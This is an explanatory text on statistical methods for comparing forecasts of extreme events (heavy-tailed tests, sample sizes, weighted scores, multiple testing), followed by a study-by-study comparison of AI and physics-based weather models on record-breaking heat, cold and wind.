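The ordinary bootstrap and the Diebold–Mariano test, like the standard error of a single RMSE, become unreliable for squared errors when the errors' tail index is above 1/4, because one very large error can dominate the average difference. A bootstrap of independent cases leaves out the case with the largest error in about 37 percent of resamples, includes it once in another 37 percent and repeats it in the rest. The interval then mostly reflects how often that case was drawn, and a larger sample does not fix this.

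Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, simulated score differences with an average of exactly zero, of which 90 percent of the largest were positive. A test at the 5 percent level should reject equal skill in 5 percent of simulations. Here are the actual rates, in percent:

| Tail index of the score difference | Diebold–Mariano, 1,000 cases | Diebold–Mariano, 100,000 cases | Subsampling, 1,000 cases | Subsampling, 100,000 cases |
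|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.67 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.77 | 35.2 | 33.0 | 15.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.91 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 50.4 | 15.1 |

For squared error, the tail indices of the errors are half of these. A hundred times more data barely improves the Diebold–Mariano test. The test's error rate stayed between 3.0 and 7.6 percent when large differences were equally likely in both directions, so its poor performance comes from the combination of heavy tails and skewness.

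Frederiksen and colleagues recommend subsampling, which uses short stretches of the real record instead of full-length resamples. With 1,000 cases, they use every stretch of 47 consecutive cases. For each stretch, the evaluator divides the sum of the score differences by the square root of the sum of their squares. The middle 95 percent of these values is the range expected if the models have equal skill, and the models differ significantly if the value for the whole record falls outside it. The method needs no estimate of the tail index, but as the table shows, it is still unreliable for the heaviest tails unless the record is very long.

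The choice of method can change the conclusion. Under the standard test, one sophisticated model for forecasting emerging-market exchange rate risk was significantly better than all nine rivals. With subsampling, Frederiksen and colleagues could not rule out that simple forecasts based on recent data were just as good.

As with a single RMSE, the evaluator should check how much of the total difference comes from the largest one or two cases. Gilleland also describes a test of how often one model beats the other, which a single huge error cannot dominate. However, a model can beat the other on most days and still be far worse on the day of the flood.

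### An interval does not remove bias

All these methods measure noise. If the score itself is biased, the interval will be centred on the wrong value, and more data will only make it narrower.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist's MSE was 0.51 lower than the perfect forecaster's on the 500 or so observations in the top 5 percent. The two forecasts always differ by 2.5, so if e is the perfect forecaster's error, the score difference on each case is e² − (e + 2.5)² = −5e − 6.25. The standard deviation of e on these cases is 0.53, so the average difference has a standard error of 0.12. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, so the extremist is significantly better by a valid paired test. With a million observations in total, the interval would be roughly 0.60 to 0.65.

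Changing the bootstrap would not help, because the cases are independent, the errors are well behaved and the pairing is correct. The evaluator has to change the score instead. With the upper part of the squared error, averaged over all 10,000 cases, the same paired interval would show the perfect forecaster far ahead.

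## Deciding whether there are enough extremes to name a winner

Before comparing models, an evaluator can estimate how many extreme cases are needed. The number depends on how much the difference between their scores varies from case to case and on the smallest difference worth detecting.

### The sample-size formula

In the second town, model A had an RMSE of 3.0 °C and model B had 2.7 °C on 50 hot days. Suppose an infinitely long test would give the same RMSEs. B is then the better model, but a short test will often fail to show it.

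A result is significant at the 5 percent level if the average score difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80 percent of tests, the observed average is higher than the true difference, Δ, minus 0.84 standard errors. So if Δ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, 80 percent of tests will give a significant result. Statisticians call this percentage the power of the test. The standard error is √(Var(d) / n), where Var(d) is the variance of the score difference and n is the number of independent cases. Solving for n gives:

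n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × Var(d) / Δ² ≈ 7.85 × Var(d) / Δ²

For 90 percent power, the factor is 10.5 instead of 7.85.

In the second town, Δ is 1.71 °C². The number of hot days needed depends heavily on the correlation between the two models' errors. The last column assumes that 5 percent of days count as hot:

| Correlation between the models' errors | Var(d) | Independent hot days needed | Days in all |
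|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11.1 | 30 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 55.7 | 150 | 3,000 |
| 0 | 268.3 | 720 | 14,400 |

The town needs about eight years of forecasts if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and 39 years if the errors are uncorrelated. Both figures assume independent days and normally distributed errors. If the hot days come in five-day heatwaves like those described earlier, the effective sample size is a third of the number of days, and the town needs 25 years instead of eight.

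The formula works for any score averaged over cases. A longer test doesn't remove the selection bias in a tail-subset MSE, so it is better to apply the formula to a sound score on all days. The two ensemble systems with threshold-weighted scores of 0.050 and 0.060 °C had daily differences with a standard deviation of 0.12 °C. Detecting the difference between them takes about 1,130 independent days, or 2,830 days with the correlations assumed earlier. In Coelho's simulations with plenty of exceedances, the Diebold–Mariano test had a power of 74 to 84 percent at the sample size from this formula, so the formula is accurate enough for planning.

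Ready-made sample-size calculators can give the wrong answer because many assume two separate samples. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of two language models that answer 65 and 60 percent of questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results. Comparing them requires 1,028 questions. Three of the five formulas and tools the paper compares return a number for each separate sample, and users who multiply it by one minus the correlation get only half the questions they need. Computing the variance of the differences directly avoids this mistake.

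If the amount of data is fixed, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 2.80 standard errors. With 50 independent hot days, a correlation of 0.9 and an RMSE of 3.0 °C for A, B's RMSE would have to be about 2.4 °C or lower to meet that threshold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for language model tests, suggests using this calculation to decide whether a test is worth running.

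Δ should be the smallest difference that would change someone's decision, not the difference observed in the data. In the second town, a test on 50 hot days has a power of only 37 percent at a correlation of 0.9. Its result is significant only when the observed difference is at least 2.07 °C², so every significant result in B's favour overstates the true advantage of 1.71 °C² by at least a fifth. Smaller differences take many more days to detect. If B's RMSE were 2.85 °C, half as far from A's, the town would need about 580 independent hot days instead of 150.

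### Higher thresholds need longer records

If all errors grow by the same factor as the threshold rises, Var(d) and Δ² grow equally, so the number of exceedances needed stays the same. Exceedances become rarer, so the record has to become longer. For 150 independent exceedances:

| Share of days above the threshold | Days needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,500 | 4 |
| 5 percent | 3,000 | 8 |
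| 1 percent | 15,000 | 41 |
| 0.1 percent | 150,000 | 411 |

Coelho's paper makes the same point in its title, which calls the number of exceedances the sample size. The paper also proves that no test can distinguish certain pairs of forecasts until enough exceedances have occurred.

Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, simulated this for daily financial losses. An honest forecaster gives the correct quantile for the worst 1 percent of days, while a dishonest one gives the quantile for the worst 2.5 percent, which makes the risk look smaller. In a second version, the honest forecaster gives the 10 percent quantile and the dishonest one the 25 percent quantile, so the exaggeration is the same in proportion. This is how often the Diebold–Mariano test correctly favoured the honest forecaster:

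| Days in the test | 1 percent quantile | 10 percent quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 5 percent | 92 percent |
| 500 | 16 percent | 99.8 percent |
| 1,000 | 37 percent | 100 percent |
| 2,500 | 81 percent | 100 percent |

Ten years of data at the 1 percent level and one year at the 10 percent level each give about 25 expected exceedances and similar power.

### Ways to get more cases

A longer test period would include more extremes, but the forecasts and the climate both change over time. Weather centres regularly upgrade their models, so a ten-year archive mixes old versions with the current one. Bauer gives a similar warning about finance, where tests at extreme quantiles need several years of data and markets may change in the meantime.

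Re-running the current model on past years avoids mixing model versions. This takes a lot of computing time for a physics-based ensemble, and a faster run at lower resolution tests a different system from the one people use. AI models need much less computing time, but the decades of past weather they were trained on cannot serve as a fair test.

Pooling places adds cases quickly, but the cases are not independent. Suppose 20 towns all have the same 50 hot days, and the score differences in any two towns on the same day have a correlation of 0.3. The 1,000 cases are then equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 150 independent ones, which would be just enough. Adding more towns could never raise that number above 50 / 0.3, or about 167. The pooled result also describes the average town and may be wrong for a particular one. Wessel and colleagues advise caution in reading their maps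 of forecast skill because single events strongly affect the results at individual grid points.

Lowering the threshold requires no extra data, but the comparison then covers milder weather. Moving from the top 1 percent of days to the top 5 percent cuts the record needed from 41 years to eight, and a hospital planner would have to decide whether the eighteenth-hottest day of the year still matters. A smooth weight is a compromise that gives full weight to the most extreme thresholds and a little to moderate ones. More days then influence the score, but part of any difference between models comes from days that are only fairly warm.

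### Whether weighted scores detect more

Lerch and colleagues found little benefit in using a score that emphasises extremes to detect which forecaster handles them well. They drew observations from a standard normal distribution and compared the correct forecast with a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. As they moved the threshold further out, they enlarged the sample to keep the expected number of observations beyond it at five, which takes about 220 observations at two standard deviations and 3,700 at three.

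The ordinary logarithmic score was about as good as the weighted scores, or better, when computed on the same observations. Tests with weighted scores seemed to gain power as the threshold became more extreme, but the sample was growing too. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why the ordinary score did so well. If one of the two forecasts is the truth, the most powerful test compares the densities that the forecasts gave to every observation, which amounts to comparing their unweighted logarithmic scores, and a weighted score discards some of this information.

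Lerch and colleagues then designed a setting that should favour weighted scores. They compared two forecasts that differed only above zero, using a sample of 100 observations. The data came from either a normal or a heavy-tailed distribution. One forecast was an equal mixture of the two distributions, and the other was whichever distribution had not generated the data. Neither forecast was exactly right, but the mixture was always better.

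When the data were normal, tests with the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score favoured the mixture more often as the threshold rose, while tests with the conditional likelihood score favoured it less often. When the data were heavy-tailed, tests with all three scores favoured the mixture less often as the threshold rose, and those with the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score wrongly favoured the normal forecast more often.

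The cause is the same shortage of exceedances that produced misleading Diebold–Mariano results in Coelho's simulations. With heavy-tailed data, the true chance of exceeding the threshold of 4 is about one in 124. The mixture gives about one in 250 and the normal forecast one in 32,000. About 44 percent of samples of 100 contain no exceedance, and the forecast with the lighter tail then wins under both of these scores, whatever the true distribution is. The gains with normal data may have had the same cause, since the better forecast there also had the lighter tail.

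Bauer found the same artefact in quantile scores. Bauer simulated data whose volatility changed over time, as in real markets, and compared the correct, heavy-tailed forecast with one that assumed a normal distribution. With a year of data at the 1 percent quantile, the test significantly favoured the wrong forecast in 10.1 percent of simulations and the correct one in 0.5 percent. With ten years, the rates were 0.8 and 8.6 percent, respectively.

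Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, replied that weighted scores have a different purpose. Someone who cares only about the right tail should value a forecast that is good there and poor elsewhere as much as one that is good everywhere. In the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the forecasts were identical outside the region of interest, so ignoring that part could not help.

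Holzmann and Klar also used standard normal data, with either 100 observations or enough to expect ten above the threshold. One forecast had a heavy left tail and was correct on the right, and the other was its mirror image. Unweighted scores could not separate them and favoured each in about 2.5 percent of tests, the rate expected by chance. Weighted scores for the right side detected that the forecast with the heavy left tail was better there. With 100 observations, though, the power of the conditional likelihood score fell to zero at high thresholds because almost no observations were left above them. Holzmann and Klar also proved that the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful test among those using scores that depend only on the region of interest.

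They then compared two models of Deutsche Bank's daily share returns on 1,525 days. Only one allowed for asymmetry between gains and losses. The unweighted logarithmic score showed no significant difference (a statistic of −0.39). For losses of about 1 percent or more, the asymmetric model was significantly better under the censored likelihood score (2.38) but not under the threshold-weighted CRPS (1.38). Such losses occurred on 30 percent of days, or several hundred times, so this example is not evidence that weighted scores work for rare events.

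The two papers are compatible. Weighting removes the influence of ordinary cases. This helps if the forecasters' strengths differ between ordinary and extreme cases, but it wastes data if one forecaster is better throughout. Neither result removes the need for enough exceedances. In their study of US growth and inflation, Lerch and colleagues generally found weaker evidence with the weighted score than with the ordinary CRPS.

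### False winners from many tests

Evaluators rarely make just one comparison. Five models form ten pairs, and testing each pair on three thresholds, four variables and five lead times requires 600 tests. If all five models were equally good, about 30 of those tests would be significant at the 5 percent level. Even with only ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false winner is 40 percent (*P values and the search for significance*). Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, criticises meteorologists for routinely testing each point on a map separately and reporting every significant one without adjusting for the number of tests.

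Low power makes this worse. Statistics Done Wrong's *The p value and the base rate fallacy* uses the example of a hundred candidate cancer drugs, of which ten work. Tests with 80 percent power find eight of the ten, and about 4.5 of the other 90 pass by chance, so more than a third of the apparent successes are false. At 37 percent power, as with the 50 hot days, more than half would be false.

The p-value of a test is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the forecasters were equally good. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent level by the number of tests. This limits the chance of even one false winner, but Verhoeven et al. (2005) warn that it costs a lot of power when there are many tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones:

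1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in position i a limit of 0.05 × i / m.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its limit. That test and all those before it are significant.

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on five variables:

| Variable | p-value | Limit | At or below its limit? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
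| Rain | 0.022 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| Cold | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| Wind | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| Snow | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

Rain counts as significant because cold, which comes later in the list, has a p-value below its limit. Wind would also be significant without a correction, while only heat would be significant with Bonferroni.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for common kinds of positive correlation. It also requires valid p-values, so the procedure cannot correct a test that favours light tails because there are too few exceedances. Wessel and colleagues applied the procedure to 420 comparisons with ECMWF's ensemble, and all remained significant, but they all used the same year of weather.

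In *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) instead widen the confidence intervals so that together they contain all the true skill scores with a chosen probability. They compared a model of the US economy whose coefficients change over time with one whose coefficients are fixed. The flexible model was better at every lead time, by 15 percent at the shortest. Allowing for correlation over time roughly doubled the width of the ordinary intervals, and covering all lead times at once widened them considerably more. With these wider intervals, the improvement was significant only up to three quarters ahead.

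### Fixing the comparison in advance

No correction can account for tests that the evaluator doesn't report. Someone who tries the 90th, 95th, 98th and 99th percentiles and publishes only the one with the clearest winner has still run four tests. According to the article on p-values, choosing a result because of its outcome causes selection bias whether or not the evaluator carried out the other tests.

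It is therefore best to write down the main comparison before seeing any scores. The description should include the threshold, reference data, metric, lead time, type of interval and smallest difference of interest. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) proposes this approach for tests of compressed language models. The test designer commits to a sample size, a significance level, a power and a cautious guess at how often the two models will disagree, then calculates the detectable difference from these.

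*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, also limits significance tests to large pooled groups of cases. Evaluators report smaller groups with an interval and no test, and the analysis program labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample". A weather comparison could likewise test heat over all land areas together and give only intervals for single countries.

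The plan should include the end date. An evaluator who adds another month of data whenever the result falls short of significance will eventually get a false winner. Coelho offers an interval that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it, but it needs roughly two to three times as many cases as the Diebold–Mariano test to reach the same power.

### Reporting an inconclusive result

If there are too few extremes, the evaluator can still report the data. For the second town, assuming independent days and an error correlation of 0.9, a fair statement would be:

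"On the 50 hot days, model A's mean squared error was 1.71 °C² higher than model B's (95 percent interval −0.4 to 3.8). The test could reliably detect only differences of about 3 °C² or more. We cannot tell from these data which model is more accurate on hot days."

A full report should also give the number of separate summers or heatwaves, because 50 days from one heatwave are much weaker evidence than 50 days from several. When a score is computed on all days, the number of exceedances is essential, because 1,000 days may look like a large sample even if only three are exceedances.

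Models that are "not distinguishable" may still differ, since the interval is compatible with A being slightly better and with A being much worse. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions about videos, notes that finding "no significant difference" in a small test establishes very little.

To conclude that two models are practically equal, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and show that the whole interval lies inside it. If differences of up to 0.5 °C² do not matter to the town, the interval must fit between −0.5 and 0.5. With the same variance, this would take at least 860 independent hot days, even if the observed difference were zero.

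A hospital planner who has to choose a model anyway can go by the scores over all days, as well as cost, reliability and how early each forecast arrives.

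## Applying the steps: AI and physics-based weather models on record-breaking extremes

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading AI models. Within six months, three other teams had published comparisons that mostly favoured AI. All four teams drew on WeatherBench 2, a public archive of weather forecasts, but chose different models, years, reference data and scores.

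In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explained that AI models tend to stay within the extremes of their training data, as if they had an "implicit ceiling". The later studies are relevant to both statements.

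### The records, the models and the reference data

| Study | Test year | Forecasts | Period that defines the records | Reference data | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2020, repeated for 2018 | AI point forecasts against HRES | 1979–2017 | ERA5 for AI, ECMWF analysis for HRES | RMSE on observed records |
| Biegert and colleagues | 2020 | AI point forecasts against HRES | 1979–2019 | ERA5, repeated with ECMWF analysis | Threshold-weighted potential CRPS |
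| Van Velthoven and colleagues | 2022 | Four AI ensembles against ECMWF's ensemble | 1979–2021 | ERA5, repeated with ECMWF analysis | Threshold-weighted CRPS and Brier score |
| Wessel and colleagues | 2022 | Two AI ensembles against ECMWF's ensemble | 1979–2017 | ECMWF analysis, repeated with ERA5 and weather stations | Threshold-weighted CRPS and Brier score |

Each HRES forecast starts from the ECMWF analysis, an estimate of the current weather. The AI models in the first two studies are GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which were trained on decades of ERA5 data.

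In all four studies, a record is a value beyond anything in the historical period for the same grid cell and calendar month, but the studies differ in how they handle the time of day. Zhang and colleagues took the highest value at any of four times a day but mainly tested forecasts for 00 and 12 UTC, so their main test includes few or no heat records from South America, South-East Asia and Australia, where the afternoon falls at other hours. Wessel and colleagues set a separate record for each hour, so an unusually warm night also counts.

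The studies also used different grids. Zhang's and Wessel's teams used cells of 0.25 degrees, about 28 km at the equator. The other two teams used cells of 1.5 degrees, about 170 km, which smooth out mountains and coastlines.

### The original result and its noise

Over all land cases in 2020, the AI models generally had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature and wind, except that Pangu-Weather had a higher RMSE for temperature. On record-breaking cases, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days of the forecast and shrank after day five.

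Zhang and colleagues also sorted the records by how far they broke the previous one. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with this margin, mainly because their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and its forecasts for heat and wind records were only slightly too low. The team interpreted the AI models' errors as a sign of a soft cap on their forecasts near the most extreme training values, and expected AI ensembles trained on the same data to have similar trouble.

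The 2020 test contains 162,751 heat records, but each is one grid cell at one time, and a single heatwave can produce thousands of them. The published 95 percent bands treat these records as independent. Under that assumption, and with normal errors, the standard error is about 0.2 percent of the RMSE, but it would be about 5 percent if the records came from 200 separate heatwaves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring cells may count the same event several times.

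Two of their checks make noise an unlikely explanation for the ranking. They repeated the comparison for 2018, and they kept only the largest exceedance at each grid point in each month. HRES stayed ahead at almost all lead times in both. The 2018 comparison is more convincing because the monthly check removes repeats in time but not across neighbouring cells.

### How the reference data decide the ranking

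Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against the ECMWF analysis. This common practice is meant to avoid penalising a model for systematic differences between datasets, but it means the AI models and HRES are judged against different estimates of the actual weather.

Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the point forecasts for 2020 on the 1.5-degree grid, with about 4.65 million land cases at each lead time. They varied the dataset that selects the records separately from the one that measures the errors. The table gives the RMSE two days ahead, in °C for temperature and metres per second for wind. ERA5 selects the records in every column, so only the error reference changes:

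| Model | All temperatures, ERA5 | All temperatures, ECMWF analysis | Heat records, ERA5 | Heat records, ECMWF analysis | Wind records, ERA5 | Wind records, ECMWF analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.60 | 0.96 | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 0.98 | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

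On the same heat records, HRES goes from the worst of the four models to the best when the reference dataset used to compute errors changes. The same reversal occurs for cold records. It also occurs over all temperatures, so it reflects a general disagreement between the reference datasets that carries over to extremes.

The two datasets differ by about as much as the forecasts differ from either. If forecast errors were unrelated to the differences between the datasets, HRES's two scores over all temperatures would imply a typical difference of √(1.60² − 0.96²), or 1.3 °C, and GraphCast's would imply 0.9 °C. A two-day forecast is still close enough to its starting data that the difference between the datasets can decide the ranking.

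Zhang and colleagues' main comparison appears to use ERA5 to select records for every model, but to measure HRES's errors against the ECMWF analysis instead. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' table, the same pairing gives 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast. Using a different reference also removes part of the selection bias from HRES's score, since a case can enter the subset partly because ERA5 was too high there, and the ECMWF analysis may not share that error. Zhang and colleagues found the analysis slightly less extreme than ERA5 on ERA5's heat and cold records, and suggested selection as a possible reason.

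HRES stayed ahead of the AI models on observed wind records at every lead time tested, in all four combinations of selection and measurement data. But the AI models had lower wind errors than HRES across all cases when measured against ERA5.

The choice of reference dataset also changes which cases count as records. In the 2020 data of Van Velthoven and colleagues, ERA5 contains 7,754 heat records and the ECMWF analysis 4,102, but only 2,548 are in both. HRES's F1 score for heat records rises from 0.29 against ERA5 to 0.53 against the analysis, while GraphCast's falls from 0.47 to 0.40.

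This also weakens Zhang and colleagues' finding that HRES had better precision at the same recall, because precision depends on how common events are. On their grid, the ECMWF analysis exceeded the old records 5 percent more often than ERA5 for heat, but more than three times as often for cold and six times as often for wind. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data, the same HRES wind forecasts had a precision of 0.25 when verified against ERA5 and 0.50 when verified against the analysis.

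### Selecting by the forecast

Zhang and colleagues recognised that selecting cases by observed records can favour exaggerated forecasts, so they also compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both forecast a record. HRES still did better, though on far fewer cases.

Van Velthoven and colleagues made the same kind of selection with the version of GraphCast that starts from ERA5. On the 1,716 heat records that both GraphCast and HRES forecast, GraphCast had the lower RMSE against ERA5 (1.07 °C against 1.31 °C), and HRES had the lower RMSE against the analysis (0.90 °C against 1.09 °C). Here too the ranking depends on the reference, without any selection by outcome.

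For wind, selecting by the forecast removes most of HRES's advantage. On the 824 wind records that both models forecast, GraphCast had a lower error than HRES against ERA5 (0.90 versus 1.11 metres per second), and the two were almost equal against the analysis. Two days ahead, HRES predicted 4,438 wind records and GraphCast predicted 1,210, compared with 2,676 in ERA5. HRES forecasts too many wind records relative to ERA5, which improves its score when only observed records are counted.

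The forecast counts also show that the AI models can forecast values beyond previous records. GraphCast forecast 3,888 heat records two days ahead, about half as many as ERA5 contains. FuXi forecast 4,616 heat records at two days but 1,158 at ten days, and only 38 wind records at ten days. Much of that decline is expected from a model that forecasts the mean, because mean forecasts become less extreme as the weather becomes less predictable. A local record may also resemble conditions that the model has seen elsewhere in the world, so forecasting one does not always require extrapolation.

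### Rescoring the point forecasts

Biegert and colleagues converted the same models' point forecasts into probability distributions and scored them on all cases with the threshold-weighted potential CRPS. They covered the whole globe, including the oceans, with 702 forecasts at each grid point and lead times from one to ten days. They evaluated air pressure and daily rainfall as well as temperature and wind.

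GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records for every variable, type of record and lead time. FuXi was usually close to GraphCast, and Pangu-Weather was competitive mainly for wind and record low pressure. The models ranked in nearly the same order on records as on ordinary weather.

The evidence is much weaker at single locations. For values above the 99th percentile, FuXi scored best in 28 percent of combinations of grid point, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26 percent and HRES in 19 percent. But in 93.5 percent of combinations, the tests did not find any one model significantly better than all the others, or all the AI models significantly better than HRES. A map of the best-scoring model at each point is therefore mostly noise. This does not contradict the global averages, because beating every rival is hard and one year contains few such extremes at any one point.

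The potential CRPS is also optimistic, and it puts single runs such as HRES at a disadvantage. When Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions for Pangu-Weather and HRES to earlier years instead, the scores at the 1st and 99th percentiles rose by more than the difference between the two models. For pressure one day ahead, they rose to about six times their previous value. The ranking stayed largely the same.

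Biegert and colleagues then scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against ECMWF analyses. GraphCast was still generally ahead of HRES, but Pangu-Weather beat HRES mainly on record low pressure and wind. Zhang and colleagues had compared the same kinds of forecast for the same year, also against ECMWF's own data, and found HRES ahead on observed records. The results most likely differ because Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the errors on records, while Biegert and colleagues measured how well the forecasts distinguish record cases from the rest after correction.

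A newer comparison includes Zhang among its authors. Biegert and colleagues summarise it in their discussion. It tested operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a third AI model, Aurora, against HRES on records in 2022. All four models started from the same analysis, which also served as the reference. Three results depend on the score:

- On observed records only, HRES was ahead.
- Under the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones.
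- Under Taggart's weighted squared error, HRES was worst at longer lead times.

The AI models mostly missed records, while most of HRES's weighted error came from false alarms. The team attributed the different rankings mainly to miscalibration, and less to differences in how well the models could tell records from ordinary cases.

### AI ensembles on all cases

Zhang and colleagues tested only point forecasts. The two October studies examined their expectation that AI ensembles would also struggle.

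Van Velthoven and colleagues compared ECMWF's ensemble with the AI systems ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, Google's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of Google's GenCast. They evaluated forecasts over land outside Antarctica at 710 times in 2022. Measured against ERA5, all four AI systems had better threshold-weighted scores than ECMWF's ensemble for heat and cold records at every lead time. Two days ahead, their scores were 18 to 34 percent better for heat and 34 to 41 percent better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage was 2 to 10 percent for heat and 9 to 17 percent for cold.

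Results for wind records were mixed. Two days ahead, three systems were 16 to 19 percent better than ECMWF's ensemble, while GenCast-mini was 29 percent worse. ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast were better than ECMWF's ensemble on wind records but had worse ordinary scores for wind.

To test more extreme events, the team raised the threshold above the old record in steps of the local standard deviation of monthly extremes. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI advantage in two-day heat forecasts grew to 55 to 62 percent. For cold, it shrank for three of the four systems but stayed at 20 percent or more. In ten-day wind forecasts, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 fell about 5 percent behind.

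Of the 5,129 heat records in ERA5, only 28 were that extreme, compared with 203 cold records and 200 wind records. Each record is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave covering 14 cells at two test times could account for all 28. Van Velthoven and colleagues give no confidence intervals and call their comparisons descriptive. A 60 percent advantage at this level shows that the AI systems avoided false alarms in 2022, but it is very weak evidence of how they handle such heat when it occurs.

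Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, but gave intervals. They compared WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble, both raw and after a statistical correction fitted to earlier years. The table shows the improvement in the Brier score for heat records over the raw ensemble, three days ahead, against the ECMWF analysis:

| System | Improvement | 90 percent interval |
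|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24 percent | 23 to 26 |
| Operational GenCast | 21 percent | 20 to 22 |
| Corrected ECMWF ensemble | 14 percent | 13 to 15 |

The five-day block bootstrap intervals are narrow because the scores average over all land on every day, but the intervals reflect only the weather of 2022. The advantage also varied by region, and was only 1 to 2 percent for the operational GenCast on records in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes.

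The AI ensembles also completely missed fewer records. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than all 50 ECMWF members had forecast both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

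### When the record-only score disagrees

In Van Velthoven and colleagues' study, WeatherNext 2 scored 21 percent better than ECMWF's ensemble on heat records two days ahead across all cases. On observed records alone, its ordinary CRPS was 3 percent worse (1.345 °C against 1.305 °C). At a threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, it was 61 percent better across all cases but 18 percent worse on the 28 cases that exceeded the threshold.

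The likely cause is that ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat far more often than ERA5 recorded it. This improves its score on the 28 exceedances but worsens it on the millions of other cases. The better all-case score is therefore weak evidence that a system performs well during the worst heat.

For cold, the AI advantage does extend to the observed exceedances. At two standard deviations beyond the record, all four AI systems scored better on these cases. WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted score on them was 0.38 °C, about half the 0.74 °C for ECMWF's ensemble.

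Wessel and colleagues' corrected ECMWF ensemble is another example of the forecaster's dilemma. It did about as well as the AI ensembles on RMSE over observed records and on the share of records missed, but clearly worse on the proper scores. It also forecast too many records, which improves results on both record-only measures.

### Comparing the frequency ratios

Both October studies check whether the systems forecast records as often as they occur, but they define the ratio in opposite ways. Wessel and colleagues divide the observed number by the forecast number and report 1.48 for ECMWF's ensemble on heat records three days ahead, which means it forecast too few. Van Velthoven and colleagues divide the forecast number by the observed number and report 8.31 for the same ensemble two days ahead at two standard deviations beyond the record, which means it forecast far too many.

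Here are both sets as forecast divided by observed:

| System | Records, 3 days ahead, ECMWF analysis | Two standard deviations beyond the record, 2 days ahead, ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.68 | 8.31 |
| Corrected ECMWF ensemble | 1.39 | – |
| WeatherNext 2 | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| Operational GenCast | about 1.05 | – |
| GenCast-mini | – | 2.52 |
| U-Cast | – | 2.22 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | – | 0.64 |

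The columns still cannot be compared directly. The right-hand column is based on 28 cases, and a few more or fewer would change every ratio in it. The historical periods and grids also differ. Wessel and colleagues include warm nights and, judging by their number of land cells, Antarctica, which Van Velthoven and colleagues leave out.

The choice of reference probably also matters a great deal. ECMWF's ensemble has a climate similar to that of the ECMWF analysis. Where that climate is warmer than ERA5's, the ensemble will often forecast heat beyond an ERA5 record, and these forecasts count as false alarms when ERA5 also supplies the observations. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch may explain some of the AI advantage, especially its growth at higher heat thresholds.

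### The reference problem in the ensemble studies

When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored forecasts against the ECMWF analysis instead of ERA5, the ordinary two-day temperature scores of ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini were 43 to 61 percent worse than those of ECMWF's ensemble. WeatherNext 2's scores were 31 percent better. Its developers had fine-tuned it on ECMWF analyses, while the other three systems learned from ERA5 and start their forecasts from it. Those three also generally did worse than the ensemble on heat records, but they mostly did better at higher thresholds.

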